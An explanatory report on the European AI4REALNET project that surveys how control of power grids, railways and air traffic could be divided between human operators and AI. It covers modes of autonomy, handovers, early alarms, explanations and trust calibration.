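# The AI4REALNET framework: levels of autonomy, shared decisions and mutual learning between operators and AI

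## The project, the control rooms and the design of the framework

AI4REALNET, short for "AI for REAL-world NETwork operation", is a European research project on using artificial intelligence to run power grids, railways and air traffic. Today, human operators in control rooms run these networks and make the decisions, using software that mostly provides information. The project's members are developing AI systems that would make some of these decisions, along with a conceptual framework for dividing the work between people and machines.

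The project runs from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2027, according to the University of Kassel's *AI4REALNET* page. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates its 17 partners. The European Union pays close to €4 million through its research programme Horizon Europe (grant 101119527), and the Swiss government pays another €2 million, according to INESC TEC's *Artificial Intelligence and humans collaborate to increase safety of critical infrastructures*. Five partners operate networks: RTE and TenneT run electricity transmission grids, Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) run railways, and NAV Portugal manages air traffic. Most of the others are universities and applied research institutes, including Delft, Linköping, Politecnico di Milano and Fraunhofer, and one is an Austrian AI company, enliteAI.

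The EU's official summary, CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, lists two goals for the project. One is to develop new decision-making methods that operators of critical infrastructure can trust. The other is to help both the partners and outsiders develop and test such methods faster in open-source simulators.

### Three control rooms

The typical problem on a power grid is an overloaded line. Current heats the line and makes the metal expand, and past a certain point protection equipment disconnects the line automatically. The current then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of such failures can cause a blackout. Operators have to keep flows within limits both when all equipment is working and when any single element goes out of service, a standard known as N − 1. To relieve an overload, they can reroute current by reconnecting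 lines inside a substation, limit consumption, draw on batteries, or tell power stations to change their output.

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (iScience, 2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report that engineers still search for the right remedy largely by hand, trying out ideas in simulation software and relying on experience. Every remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a line will disconnect in twenty minutes and a power station needs fifteen to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose that option.

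Railway dispatchers regularly have to adjust the timetable. When a train fails on the line, for example, they decide which trains wait, which take another track and which stop at a different platform. Each choice delays or frees other trains further along, so a decision that makes sense locally can cause problems two stations away an hour later. The Swiss network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and about 1.32 million passengers used it each day in 2023, according to the project's position paper, *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024). Rescheduling the trains is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

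In air traffic, the project focuses on sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage. Supervisors split a sector when it has too much traffic for one team, which requires extra staff, and merge quiet sectors to free staff. They can plan for a military exercise an hour or two ahead, but they have only minutes to respond when a controller falls ill. The information they need is spread across several platforms, and no integrated tool helps them weigh flight time and fuel against each controller's workload.

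The industrial partners wrote six use cases around this work, two for each domain. In the first grid case, an assistant recommends remedies for congestion. The second covers moving such an assistant from simulation to a real grid with noisy or missing data. In the railway cases, one system reschedules trains automatically and another only advises the dispatcher. In the air traffic cases, one assistant is for splitting sectors and another is for rerouting flights around military areas.

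The three networks are very different, but when the partners compared the decisions each one requires in a joint workshop, they found strong similarities: a huge number of possible actions, uncertain forecasts, several people working to different time horizons, and conflicting objectives. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the framework, adds that railways and air traffic resemble each other most, while the consequences of a decision remain particular to each domain. The case for a common framework therefore rests on the judgement of people who know the work well but also belong to the project, and it supports a common vocabulary better than common software.

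### Learning agents and simulators

Much of the project's AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the flows on a grid), takes an action (such as opening a switch) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state) that maximizes the expected total reward.

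In the notation of the position paper, the best policy π over a horizon of H steps maximises

E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ],

where s is the state, a the action that the policy picks and R the reward. The expectation E is there because the same action can lead to different outcomes, depending on weather, demand or breakdowns. The formula also makes plain how much hangs on R. An agent with a reward for avoiding overloads, and nothing else, has no reason to spare the operator a plan with fifteen switching steps.

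Agents can't learn by trial and error on a live network, so they train in open-source simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. The main technical obstacle is size. In Grid2Op, an agent can choose from more than 65,000 distinct actions even on a simplified grid. One of the simulator's realistic test grids has 118 substations, while Mussi and colleagues, in the position paper, count more than 25,000 in the French network. They propose breaking the problem into smaller ones, with several agents that each handle a region or a subtask. This would make learning easier but sacrifice some accuracy, because each agent would work with only part of the information.

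### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection to full automation, which may look like the natural end of this work if an agent can search thousands of options in seconds. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as slow and unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that could not be automated, above all watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

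People are bad at monitoring automation. Their attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fades within about half an hour. When they have to take over, the situation is unusual, they are out of practice at manual control, and they have not followed the process closely enough to know its present state. Operators are therefore less prepared to take over when the automation usually works well. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

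Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, extended the argument in 2023 in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers could write down the rules of the automation that Bainbridge knew, but a system that learns from data is harder to inspect and may change over time, so operators struggle to learn where its limits lie. Its hidden biases can also carry over into their judgement. Mussi and colleagues take from Endsley's paper the practical requirement that an AI system should detect when a situation lies outside its competence and inform the operator. One Learning to Run a Power Network competition for grid-control agents already scores them partly on how well they raise an alarm about a problem they cannot solve.

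The project's researchers accept the diagnosis. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues write that current decision-support systems often increase monotonous monitoring, which makes users less engaged and overstrains them. Even so, the automated railway use case comes close to the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, because the AI reschedules the trains and a human constantly monitors it. The human also adjusts the system's settings and judges when it needs retraining. Only trials with dispatchers could show whether these extra tasks are enough to keep them alert and maintain their skills.

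However, an operator who searches by hand under a five-minute limit will sometimes miss a remedy that an agent would have found, and wind and solar power make the grid harder to predict every year. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to divide the work carefully, but it does not determine how much of it a machine should do.

### Functions, components and the flow of information

Leyli-abadi and colleagues turned these concerns into a system design. They used ARCADIA, an engineering method in which designers describe a system from several viewpoints before anyone builds it. The operational view covers the operators, supervisors, regulators and simulators the system deals with. The functional view covers what the system has to do, and the logical view covers which parts do it.

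They count eight functions, though their description runs to nine activities; perhaps talking with the operator and collecting feedback count as one. On a power grid the activities would work roughly like this:

1. The system determines the present context from its simulator and from outside data.
2. It anticipates events, for instance that a line will overload at five o'clock when the wind picks up.
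3. It selects a mode of interaction, meaning how much of the task falls to the AI and how much to the human.
4. It assists with the decision, for example by proposing remedies.
5. It exchanges information with the operator while the decision takes shape.
6. It collects the operator's feedback on the help.
7. It learns from what the operator actually did.
8. It checks compliance with regulations.
9. It monitors the AI's own behaviour for anomalies.

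An ordinary recommendation tool covers little more than the first, second and fourth of these. The designers included the rest because they expect the operator to stay involved and the AI to change with use.

The paper describes the five components of the logical view without numbering them. They are most likely the decision environment, the human, the AI agent, the interface between human and AI, and the compliance check. The human and the AI receive information separately from the decision environment, meaning the network with its events and constraints. This matters for Bainbridge's problem, because an operator who sees the grid only through the AI's summary could hardly notice when the summary is wrong. Both then work on the decision through the interface, where the AI supplies forecasts, options and other support for the operator's thinking and learns from the operator's feedback. The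 design also provides for continuous evaluation of the AI on properties such as robustness (steady performance when conditions vary), generalisation to new situations, and scalability to larger networks.

Before a decision counts as final, somebody checks it against key performance indicators for trustworthiness, which are measurable criteria agreed beforehand. This is the least worked-out part of the design. Leyli-abadi and colleagues assign the check to a "regulatory officer", a "regulatory agent" and a "regulatory authority" in different places, and they specify no time for it. A person could review a plan for tomorrow's congestion, but it is hard to see how they could review a remedy for an overload with five minutes to spare, unless software runs the check or the officer approves whole classes of action in advance.

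To demonstrate their framework, the authors applied it to GridOptions, a tool already used in one transmission operator's control room to recommend congestion remedies. GridOptions gives operators a set of different plans to compare, but so far it does little to support their learning and still lacks measures of its own uncertainty. The exercise shows that the framework can describe an existing tool and identify gaps in it. It did not test whether filling those gaps would lead to better decisions.

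### Trustworthiness as a design requirement

The ethical side of the framework starts from ALTAI, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. Organisations use this questionnaire to assess their own AI systems on matters such as human oversight, technical robustness, accountability and effects on society. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply it at the design stage by rewriting its questions as requirements. For example, a question about whether users might rely on the system too much would become a requirement to limit over-reliance, with an indicator to measure it.

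A philosophical dispute lies behind this choice. Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be trustworthy at all, since trust between people depends on motives and moral obligations, and an AI system has neither. The framework avoids the comparison with people by defining trustworthiness as compliance with specific ethical requirements, which engineers can test. But this definition also means that a system's trustworthiness is limited by how complete its list of requirements is, and Endsley's point was that the limits of a learning system are hard to know in advance.

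The framework uses a method from natural disaster management for risks that the list misses. The method splits risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is the weakness of their walls. For a grid assistant, one might reduce the hazard by using a more robust model, the exposure by restricting the lines it can act on, and the vulnerability by keeping operators in practice at manual control.

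When the project applied ALTAI to its own use cases, the results mostly concerned robustness. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues conclude that such systems must withstand cyberattacks and corrupted data, notify operators clearly when something fails, and allow a return to manual control. They also call for final decisions to remain under human supervision, but concede that it is an open question how far human oversight is feasible in practice.

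### The founding documents

The framework was developed over about two years. The position paper of June 2024 set out the mathematics, short versions of the six use cases and a research agenda. Leyli-Abadi, Meddeb and colleagues (2024) published the foundational report, *Design of a holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, in September 2024. According to a short summary, AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, the report formally specifies the use cases, provides social as well as technical performance indicators, and presents a framework intended to apply across domains.

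The April 2025 paper summarised the framework, including its functions, its components and the GridOptions exercise. The iScience article, published in September 2025, starts from the operators' work to argue for six research theses, and proposes combining two older methods from cognitive engineering. The Joint Control Framework shows on a timeline which agent perceives, decides and acts at each moment. Ecological Interface Design shows the limits on safe action, physical and otherwise, on the screen. Together they would help a designer decide what to show an operator and when. Over the same period, the project's psychologists published separate papers on AI support and job design, and another team drew up the test programme.

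The fullest version is a sixty-page book chapter by Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Holistic Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Safety-Critical Systems*, which includes risk assessment and ALTAI in the framework. They argue that the work is needed because no holistic framework joins human expertise with AI, and existing frameworks are specific to single sectors. Some of those narrower frameworks are already ambitious. Fan and colleagues, for example, had proposed a system for power dispatching in which operators and AI learn from each other and tasks move between them during operation.

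## Three ways of dividing control, and how authority changes hands

An AI system can take over part of an operator's task. On a power grid, it might watch the flows and leave the switching to people, or do the switching once a person has chosen a plan. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

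Leyli-abadi and colleagues define the first of AI4REALNET's three modes using the same stages. The other two modes also fit these stages, with a little interpretation.

| Stage | AI-assisted full human control | Joint human-AI decision-making | Full AI-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Mostly the AI | Both, independently | The AI, within each function |
| Interpreting it | Mostly the AI | Both, independently | The AI, within each function |
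| Selecting a decision | The human, possibly from options the AI proposes | Either | The AI within each function; the human chooses which functions to use |
| Carrying it out | The human | Either | The AI |

The joint mode depends on two-way communication, because each side has to know what the other is doing, when and how. In full AI-based control, the AI runs what the framework calls "autonomous primitives". The operator combines these simple functions to complete a task and can understand them without knowing their inner workings.

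The boundaries between the modes are not firm. An operator who always follows the top recommendation would still have "full human control", because the term depends on who carries out the action. In the joint mode, Leyli-abadi and colleagues write, co-learning may require the AI to give only advice, which the human accepts, rejects or modifies. An AI limited in this way has no authority to act, so by the four stages it belongs in the first mode. The EU's progress report for October 2024 to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, calls the second level "human–AI co-learning". This adds to the confusion because the name describes what the two sides gain from working together without specifying which of them may act.

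### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Engineers often say a human is "in the loop" if they take part in each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts while they watch and can step in. By these definitions, the human is in the loop in the first mode and on the loop in the third. In the joint mode, the human could be either, depending on whether the AI needs approval for its own actions.

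The project's papers use the labels differently. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe "human-in-the-loop mechanisms" for collaboration between operators and AI, which suggests the joint mode. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues use the term for keeping final decisions under human supervision, and later for a person who directs largely autonomous agents. An earlier competition for grid-control agents, described below, had "humans in the loop" even though the agents ran the simulated grid themselves and only alerted a person when unsure.

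In *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) borrow another scale from the computer scientist Tim Miller, which runs from human on the loop through human in the loop to machine in the loop. They list three forms of support along it: recommendations, "cognitive forcing" (the human makes an initial decision before the AI comments on it) and evaluative AI. If these forms match the three points on the scale in order, a tool that only recommends actions counts as human on the loop, even though nothing happens until the human acts.

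The engineers' labels seem to describe who has the authority to act, while Miller's scale seems to describe who does the reasoning. An operator can have all the authority and do very little of the reasoning, so a description of a system needs to cover both.

### One overload in three modes

The Last Time To Decide (the deadline minus the time a remedy takes to work) shows what the modes mean in practice. The figures below are made up for illustration.

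At 16:00, a forecast shows that a line will overload and disconnect at 17:00. One remedy, reconfiguring a substation, takes 10 minutes, so its Last Time To Decide is 16:50. Another, reducing a power station's output, takes 40 minutes, so the operator has to choose it by 16:20. The operator needs 15 minutes to check either plan in a simulator.

Under **AI-assisted full human control**, the AI reports the forecast and proposes both remedies. The operator can check both if they start with the power station, but if they check the substation plan first and reject it at 16:15, they have no time left to check the power station. The AI could therefore help a great deal just by sorting the options by deadline, without choosing between them.

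In **joint human-AI decision-making**, either the operator or the AI may act. The operator examines the power station while the AI examines the substation, and both are ready by 16:15. If both act without telling each other, the combined change could overload another line.

**Full AI-based control.** Earlier in the shift, the operator switched on a function that reconfigures substations to keep lines in the region within their limits. The function could solve the problem at 16:01. But suppose it waits for a better forecast and stops receiving measurements at 16:30. The operator now has to take over, can no longer use the power station, and has only five minutes left to start checking the substation plan.

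The air traffic use case, in which an assistant helps supervisors split and merge sectors, has a similar range. Mussi and colleagues write in the iScience article that at the lower levels of automation, the supervisor evaluates the AI's recommendations, asks for explanations and adjusts the plan. The next level is "management by consent", in which the AI carries out a plan once a human approves it. At the highest level, the AI changes the sectors automatically and the human can only revise the result afterwards.

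Management by consent does not fit neatly into any of the three modes. The AI carries out the action, which the first mode rules out, but it cannot act independently, as it can in the joint mode. Revising an action later is a weaker safeguard than approving it beforehand. A supervisor could merge two sectors again, but by then controllers would already have taken responsibility for the aircraft in them.

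### Passing control between human and AI

In the framework, a fault in full AI-based control should trigger a fallback to lower levels of automation, where humans can intervene with the finest possible control. On a grid, an operator who had been giving the AI goals for a region might have to operate individual switches. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that operators should ideally never need to intervene in the "black-box" functions, so having to do the same work by hand after a fault would be demanding.

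Adjustable autonomy is less abrupt, because people can change the AI's share of authority during operation. CORDIS lists it among the project's methods for co-learning. The framework also includes a function for selecting the mode of interaction, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues give no rule for when to switch. Koster's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), discusses a candidate method by Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling that assigns each task according to its complexity, its urgency and the abilities of the human and the machine. In Koster's example, the machine handles routine or time-critical calculations and the human handles new or ambiguous situations. But an emergency is often both urgent, which favours the machine, and new, which favours the human.

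Mussi and colleagues propose giving the human a more active role as a "director", who gives instructions to one or more AI agents that divide the work among themselves. CORDIS reports that the project has developed designs in which several agents negotiate under human supervision. For example, the agent for one region of a power grid might propose sending more current through a neighbouring region, whose agent might object because that region's lines are nearly full. The director could then decide which region has priority. Mussi and colleagues argue that directing keeps people more engaged and better informed than ordinary supervision does. This is plausible because the director makes decisions throughout the shift, but they cite no trial comparing the two roles.

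### Early alarms

A handover works better if it starts before the AI fails. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an early competition built around this idea. Agents ran a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios and were supposed to raise an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions.

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget that had a maximum of 3, fell by 1 with each alarm and recovered by 1.5 per day. They set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes before a failure, to give the operator time to study the problem. Alarms raised less than 10 minutes ahead were too late to count, and those raised more than an hour ahead were too vague.

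An agent earned 100 points for avoiding failure. If it failed, it could still earn up to 100 with a well-timed alarm that named the correct region out of three, and about a third less if it named the wrong one. An agent that failed without a valid alarm lost 200 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. Its best alarm for each of the other three came only ten minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues report that such late alarms often followed a simulated attack on a high-voltage line. They concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

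Agents have had five years to improve since then, but even a better agent could not give 35 minutes' warning of a failure that develops in ten minutes. The competition also had no human operators, only the attention budget. It measured whether agents could warn in time. The 35-minute figure for how long a person needs was an assumption.

### Charting an incident at TenneT

The project recommends that designers use Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson's Joint Control Framework, a timeline method that shows where control lies during an incident. Its charts resemble a musical score, with one set of lines for the human, another for the machine, and marks for each perception, decision and action. Each set has six lines, one for each level of abstraction. From bottom to top, the levels are physical equipment, plans, procedures, trade-offs, goals and the "frame", or the kind of situation this is.

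Koster applied the method to an incident at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. The load on one connection rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator looked for possible remedies but waited. When the load reached 120%, the operator tested two ways of rerouting the current, and neither was enough. Changing the output of power stations would have taken too long.

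The operator therefore isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but sacrificed N − 1 security, so one more failure could have caused serious trouble. The operator used the time gained to arrange for two producers to cut their output by a total of 50 MW. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero production but was producing 70 MW.

On Koster's chart, the operator makes every decision. The software displays measurements and runs calculations, but it doesn't flag that the plant's declared and actual output differ. Doing so would take little intelligence and no authority to act, and it might have saved the operator from searching through several systems. Some of the most useful help may therefore be available well before a control room lets an AI make decisions.

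### GridOptions and the step to joint decisions

Leyli-abadi and colleagues applied their framework to GridOptions, a tool in use at TenneT that plans up to 24 hours ahead. According to Koster, the tool weighs the load on the lines, both in normal operation and after a single failure, against the number and size of the switching changes. Operators then compare its plans with their own judgement.

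Leyli-abadi and colleagues place GridOptions in the first mode only. They want to introduce AI gradually so that operators, who used to devise and carry out every remedy themselves, can learn to work with it and stay motivated. Before the tool moves to a more advanced mode, it must "sufficiently" demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability. They also call for more research on co-learning and on feedback between operators and the AI.

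These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how often a recommendation may be wrong, or over what period TenneT should measure this. GridOptions also still lacks the measures of reliability and robustness needed to test whether the conditions are met. For now, the decision to move on would depend on the judgement of people close to the tool. Jan Viebahn of TenneT, for example, co-wrote the framework paper, led the main paper on GridOptions and supervised Koster's project at the company.

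Koster's thesis asks how GridOptions could move from assistance to joint decisions. He observed eight operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. He found that forecasts ran only every one to three hours and often disagreed with live conditions, and that operators had little opportunity to test their own ideas in the tools. He then designed three patterns of collaboration for different time horizons:

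- **In real time**, the AI flags a dangerous outage. The operator requests a new calculation, limited to one region and five minutes, and chooses from the results.
- **Later the same day**, the operator fixes part of a plan and the AI recalculates the rest, over several rounds. The AI then keeps checking the chosen plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator if it becomes less effective.
- **A day ahead**, forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. The operator and the AI look for a plan that works under more than one forecast, and then wait before carrying it out.

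Koster considers the same-day horizon the most promising, because forecasts are fairly reliable by then and there is still time to compare plans. That is a good reason to start joint work there. In real time, the operator has the least opportunity to question what the AI proposes.

However, the human makes every decision in all three patterns. The AI calculates, presents and suggests, but never selects a plan or operates a switch. By the framework's definition, this is closer to a much improved first mode than to joint decision-making, in which both sides can decide and act. Control-room experts helped Koster write the patterns, and engineers working on GridOptions checked that they were realistic. This is good evidence that TenneT could build them, but it does not show that operators would make better decisions with them.

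### Taking over in time

The third mode is safe only if a person who rarely acts can take over when needed. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues, like Bainbridge, doubt that such a person can stay alert and practiced. The operator in Koster's incident coped with a sudden problem, but had been following the overload before it became critical and was used to solving such problems by hand. A supervisor of an automated system might have neither advantage.

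Whether a supervisor can take over from the AI depends mostly on the time available. A supervisor could probably take over a problem forecast for tomorrow. With ten minutes left, a person who first has to work out what the AI was doing may miss the Last Time To Decide for every good remedy. In such cases, an automatic fallback that does not depend on the AI or on a fast human response would be safer.

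Mussi and colleagues point out that train rescheduling decisions cannot create dangerous situations, because the signalling system works independently of them. If an operator took over from the AI too late, trains would be delayed but would not collide. Power grids also have automatic protection, but disconnecting a line can itself start a chain of overloads. The case for full AI-based control is therefore stronger for train rescheduling than for managing grid congestion.

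Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a human to approve each action, so it does not rule out the third mode. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply, while railways and aviation come mainly under their own sector laws.

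As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 in the listed areas, including critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, which would be after AI4REALNET ends. Whether the duties already bind a grid operator depends on that postponement.

Mussi and colleagues describe an air traffic system that acts first and allows revision later, then concede that nobody yet knows how far such oversight is feasible. The system is difficult to reconcile with their call for human supervision of final decisions, because the human reviews a decision only after it has taken effect. Researchers could use a simulator to test how feasible this oversight is, by making the AI fail without warning and recording how often operators choose a workable remedy before its Last Time To Decide.

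## Explanation, trust and the operator's workload

To oversee an AI system, an operator needs enough time to step in and a way to judge what the system proposes. In the usual design, the AI suggests a remedy and gives reasons, and the operator accepts or rejects it. AI4REALNET's psychologists think this is too demanding for the operator. In *The supportive AI framework*, Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) propose that AI should instead support people's own decision-making, learning, trust and motivation.

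### The case against recommendations

The argument runs through several of the project's papers and has four steps:

1. Operators remain responsible for a decision even when an AI system suggested it.
2. They cannot properly check the suggestion, because the system weighs more data than a person can take in and uses a model they do not understand.
3. An explanation does not close this gap, because they cannot verify the explanation either and have to trust it.
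4. A recommendation with an explanation therefore does not ensure a good joint decision.

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, add that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because powerful language models replace the obvious mistakes of weak ones with subtle mistakes that people rarely catch. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues also point to the anchoring effect, in which the first piece of information people see dominates their judgement. Seeing a recommendation first can keep an operator from considering other options, and Mussi and colleagues report that no known method fully prevents this.

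However, an operator can check a remedy without understanding how the AI found it, by entering the proposed switching action into a grid simulator and looking at the resulting flows. Finding a good action among tens of thousands may be very hard even if testing one takes only minutes. The operator can't use the simulator to tell whether the forecast is right or whether the AI missed a better option, so the project's argument still holds for those questions, but it is too strong as a claim about recommendations in general.

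### What experiments have found

The position paper cites two studies for its claim that explanations do not automatically improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped participants judge when to rely on it, but did not make their final answers more accurate. Explaining which factors had influenced a prediction helped with neither. The other study, by Ngo and Krämer (2022), is about how well people understand intelligent systems, so it bears on decisions only indirectly.

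Other research gives the project firmer support. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (a small effect size of −0.23), and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

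Two later papers show that explanations can help in some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Among their 628 participants, those who saw these explanations became better at deciding on their own than those who saw ordinary ones, with no loss of accuracy.

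The maze result suggests judging explanations in control rooms by whether they give the operator something to check. An operator told "This action moves 40 MW from line A to line B, which has room for 60" can look up line B, whereas "This action has the highest expected reward" gives them nothing to check. Trained operators might use explanations better than the online participants in these experiments did, or they might have less patience for them. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situation awareness.

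### Four forms of support

The Supportive AI Framework keeps explanation but adds three other forms of support. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, illustrate them with functions for network control in general. The examples below adapt those functions to the project's three domains.

| Form | What the AI does | Example |
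|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Provides information about the network or a proposal | Marks a developing bottleneck on the railway and shows which stations it will affect |
| Exploration | Lets the operator try things out safely | Simulates two remedies for an overloaded line so that the operator can compare their effects |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to think | Asks a dispatcher which signs led them to expect that a delay would spread |
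| Mirroring | Shows operators patterns in their own behaviour | Shows an air traffic supervisor that their traffic predictions are usually too optimistic |

These forms support four human processes, starting with decision-making. Experienced operators rarely compare every option. Under time pressure, they recognise a familiar pattern and act on it, so the AI can help by pointing out early signs of trouble and places where a small intervention has a large effect. Mirroring can also reveal a bias, such as a tendency to take more risks at the end of a shift.

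To learn, operators need to improve their mental models of the network, the AI, their colleagues' work and themselves. Exploration lets them test these models. It also helps with trust, because they can find out for themselves where the AI fails. Operators' motivation depends partly on explanations of why a task matters and partly on feedback about what their choice achieved compared with the alternatives.

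The framework is based on established theories of expertise, learning and work design, but Hamouche and colleagues present their functions as a conceptual proposal and leave later studies to test whether the functions work.

### One decision with three kinds of help

Suppose a freight train breaks down and leaves one usable track between two stations. An intercity train is waiting at one end and a regional train at the other, and the dispatcher must decide which goes first.

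With a **recommendation**, the AI proposes sending the intercity first and explains that this reduces the total delay to passengers. The dispatcher can agree within seconds. But because they start from the AI's answer, they may not think of the last bus that the regional passengers need to catch.

With **cognitive forcing**, the dispatcher decides before seeing the AI's recommendation, and chooses the regional train. The AI then recommends the intercity and points out that holding it will block a platform. By then the dispatcher has already thought about the bus, and the disagreement gives them a reason to reconsider.

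**Evaluative AI** provides evidence for and against the dispatcher's hypotheses instead of recommending a decision. The dispatcher might propose that "sending the regional train first will save the bus connection without causing further delays". The AI shows that the train would arrive three minutes before the bus leaves, which supports the hypothesis, but that the waiting intercity would hold up two other trains, which counts against it. The dispatcher can then test the opposite order in the same way.

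Experiments give the two alternatives some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations among 199 participants. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that showing people evidence for and against hypotheses led to more accurate decisions than giving them recommendations, but also made them slightly more likely to reject help they should have used.

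The project's objection to recommendations also applies in part to evaluative AI. The dispatcher still has to trust the AI to some extent, because the evidence comes from a system that processes more data than they can, and they would find it hard to notice if it left out an important fact. Evaluative AI does have the advantage of giving them smaller claims to check, such as a train's arrival time, and it keeps them practising their own reasoning.

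A closer exchange can also make responsibility harder to trace. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and more involved interaction. It reports a trade-off between responsibility and explainability. If a dispatcher approves one recommendation, a log can show who proposed what. But if the dispatcher and the AI exchange several rounds of hypotheses and evidence, an investigator may struggle to reconstruct the dispatcher's reasons for the final choice.

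Existing tools do not always fit these categories. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as evaluative AI because it shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans, but they list letting operators enter their own plans as a future improvement. Until then, operators can only evaluate the plans that GridOptions proposes.

### Showing the limits of safe action

Ecological Interface Design makes proposals easier to judge by displaying the limits that any safe action must stay within. Designers first analyse the work, from the overall purpose of the system down to the location and condition of its equipment. They then show the physical laws and operating rules that restrict humans and AI alike.

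In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft might be flying at the same altitude, 50 nautical miles apart, and have to stay at least 5 apart. If they are closing, the smallest distance between them will be 50 × sin θ, where θ is the angle between their relative velocity and the line joining them, so they will come too close if θ is less than about 6 degrees. A display can run this calculation for every heading and speed available to one aircraft and shade the unsafe combinations. The controller can then see at once which options are safe and whether the AI's proposal is one of them.

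The display addresses the problem of unverifiable explanations because the controller can check the AI's proposal against the airspace instead of relying on the AI's account of its reasoning. The controller can also use the display to find errors in that reasoning. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who notices that traffic is flowing badly in strong wind and uses the interface to check whether the AI has taken the wind into account.

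Such a display shows only the limits its designers thought of, so an option made dangerous by an unforeseen hazard would still look safe. Power grids are also harder to draw than a pair of aircraft, because one switching action can change the flows on many lines at once and no simple chart can show every safe combination.

### Trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trustworthiness is a property of an AI system, while trust is a person's attitude towards it, so people can distrust a reliable system or trust a poor one. The project aims for appropriate trust, which matches what the AI can do in a particular task and context. If an AI predicts overloads well in calm weather but badly in storms, an operator with appropriate trust relies on it in calm weather and checks its predictions in storms. An operator with moderate trust in both conditions would trust it too little in calm weather and too much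 in storms.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the AI's abilities. It can lead operators to act on wrong information (errors of commission), miss a problem because the AI gave no warning (errors of omission), and stop checking the AI's output. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues describe an operator who relies on the AI during an emergency and neglects a manual intervention needed on a congested line, which could start a cascade of failures.

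Undertrust leads people to ignore good advice or leave useful functions switched off. They may also invent workarounds, such as keeping a private spreadsheet because they doubt the official forecast. In a control room, that could leave colleagues working from different information about the network.

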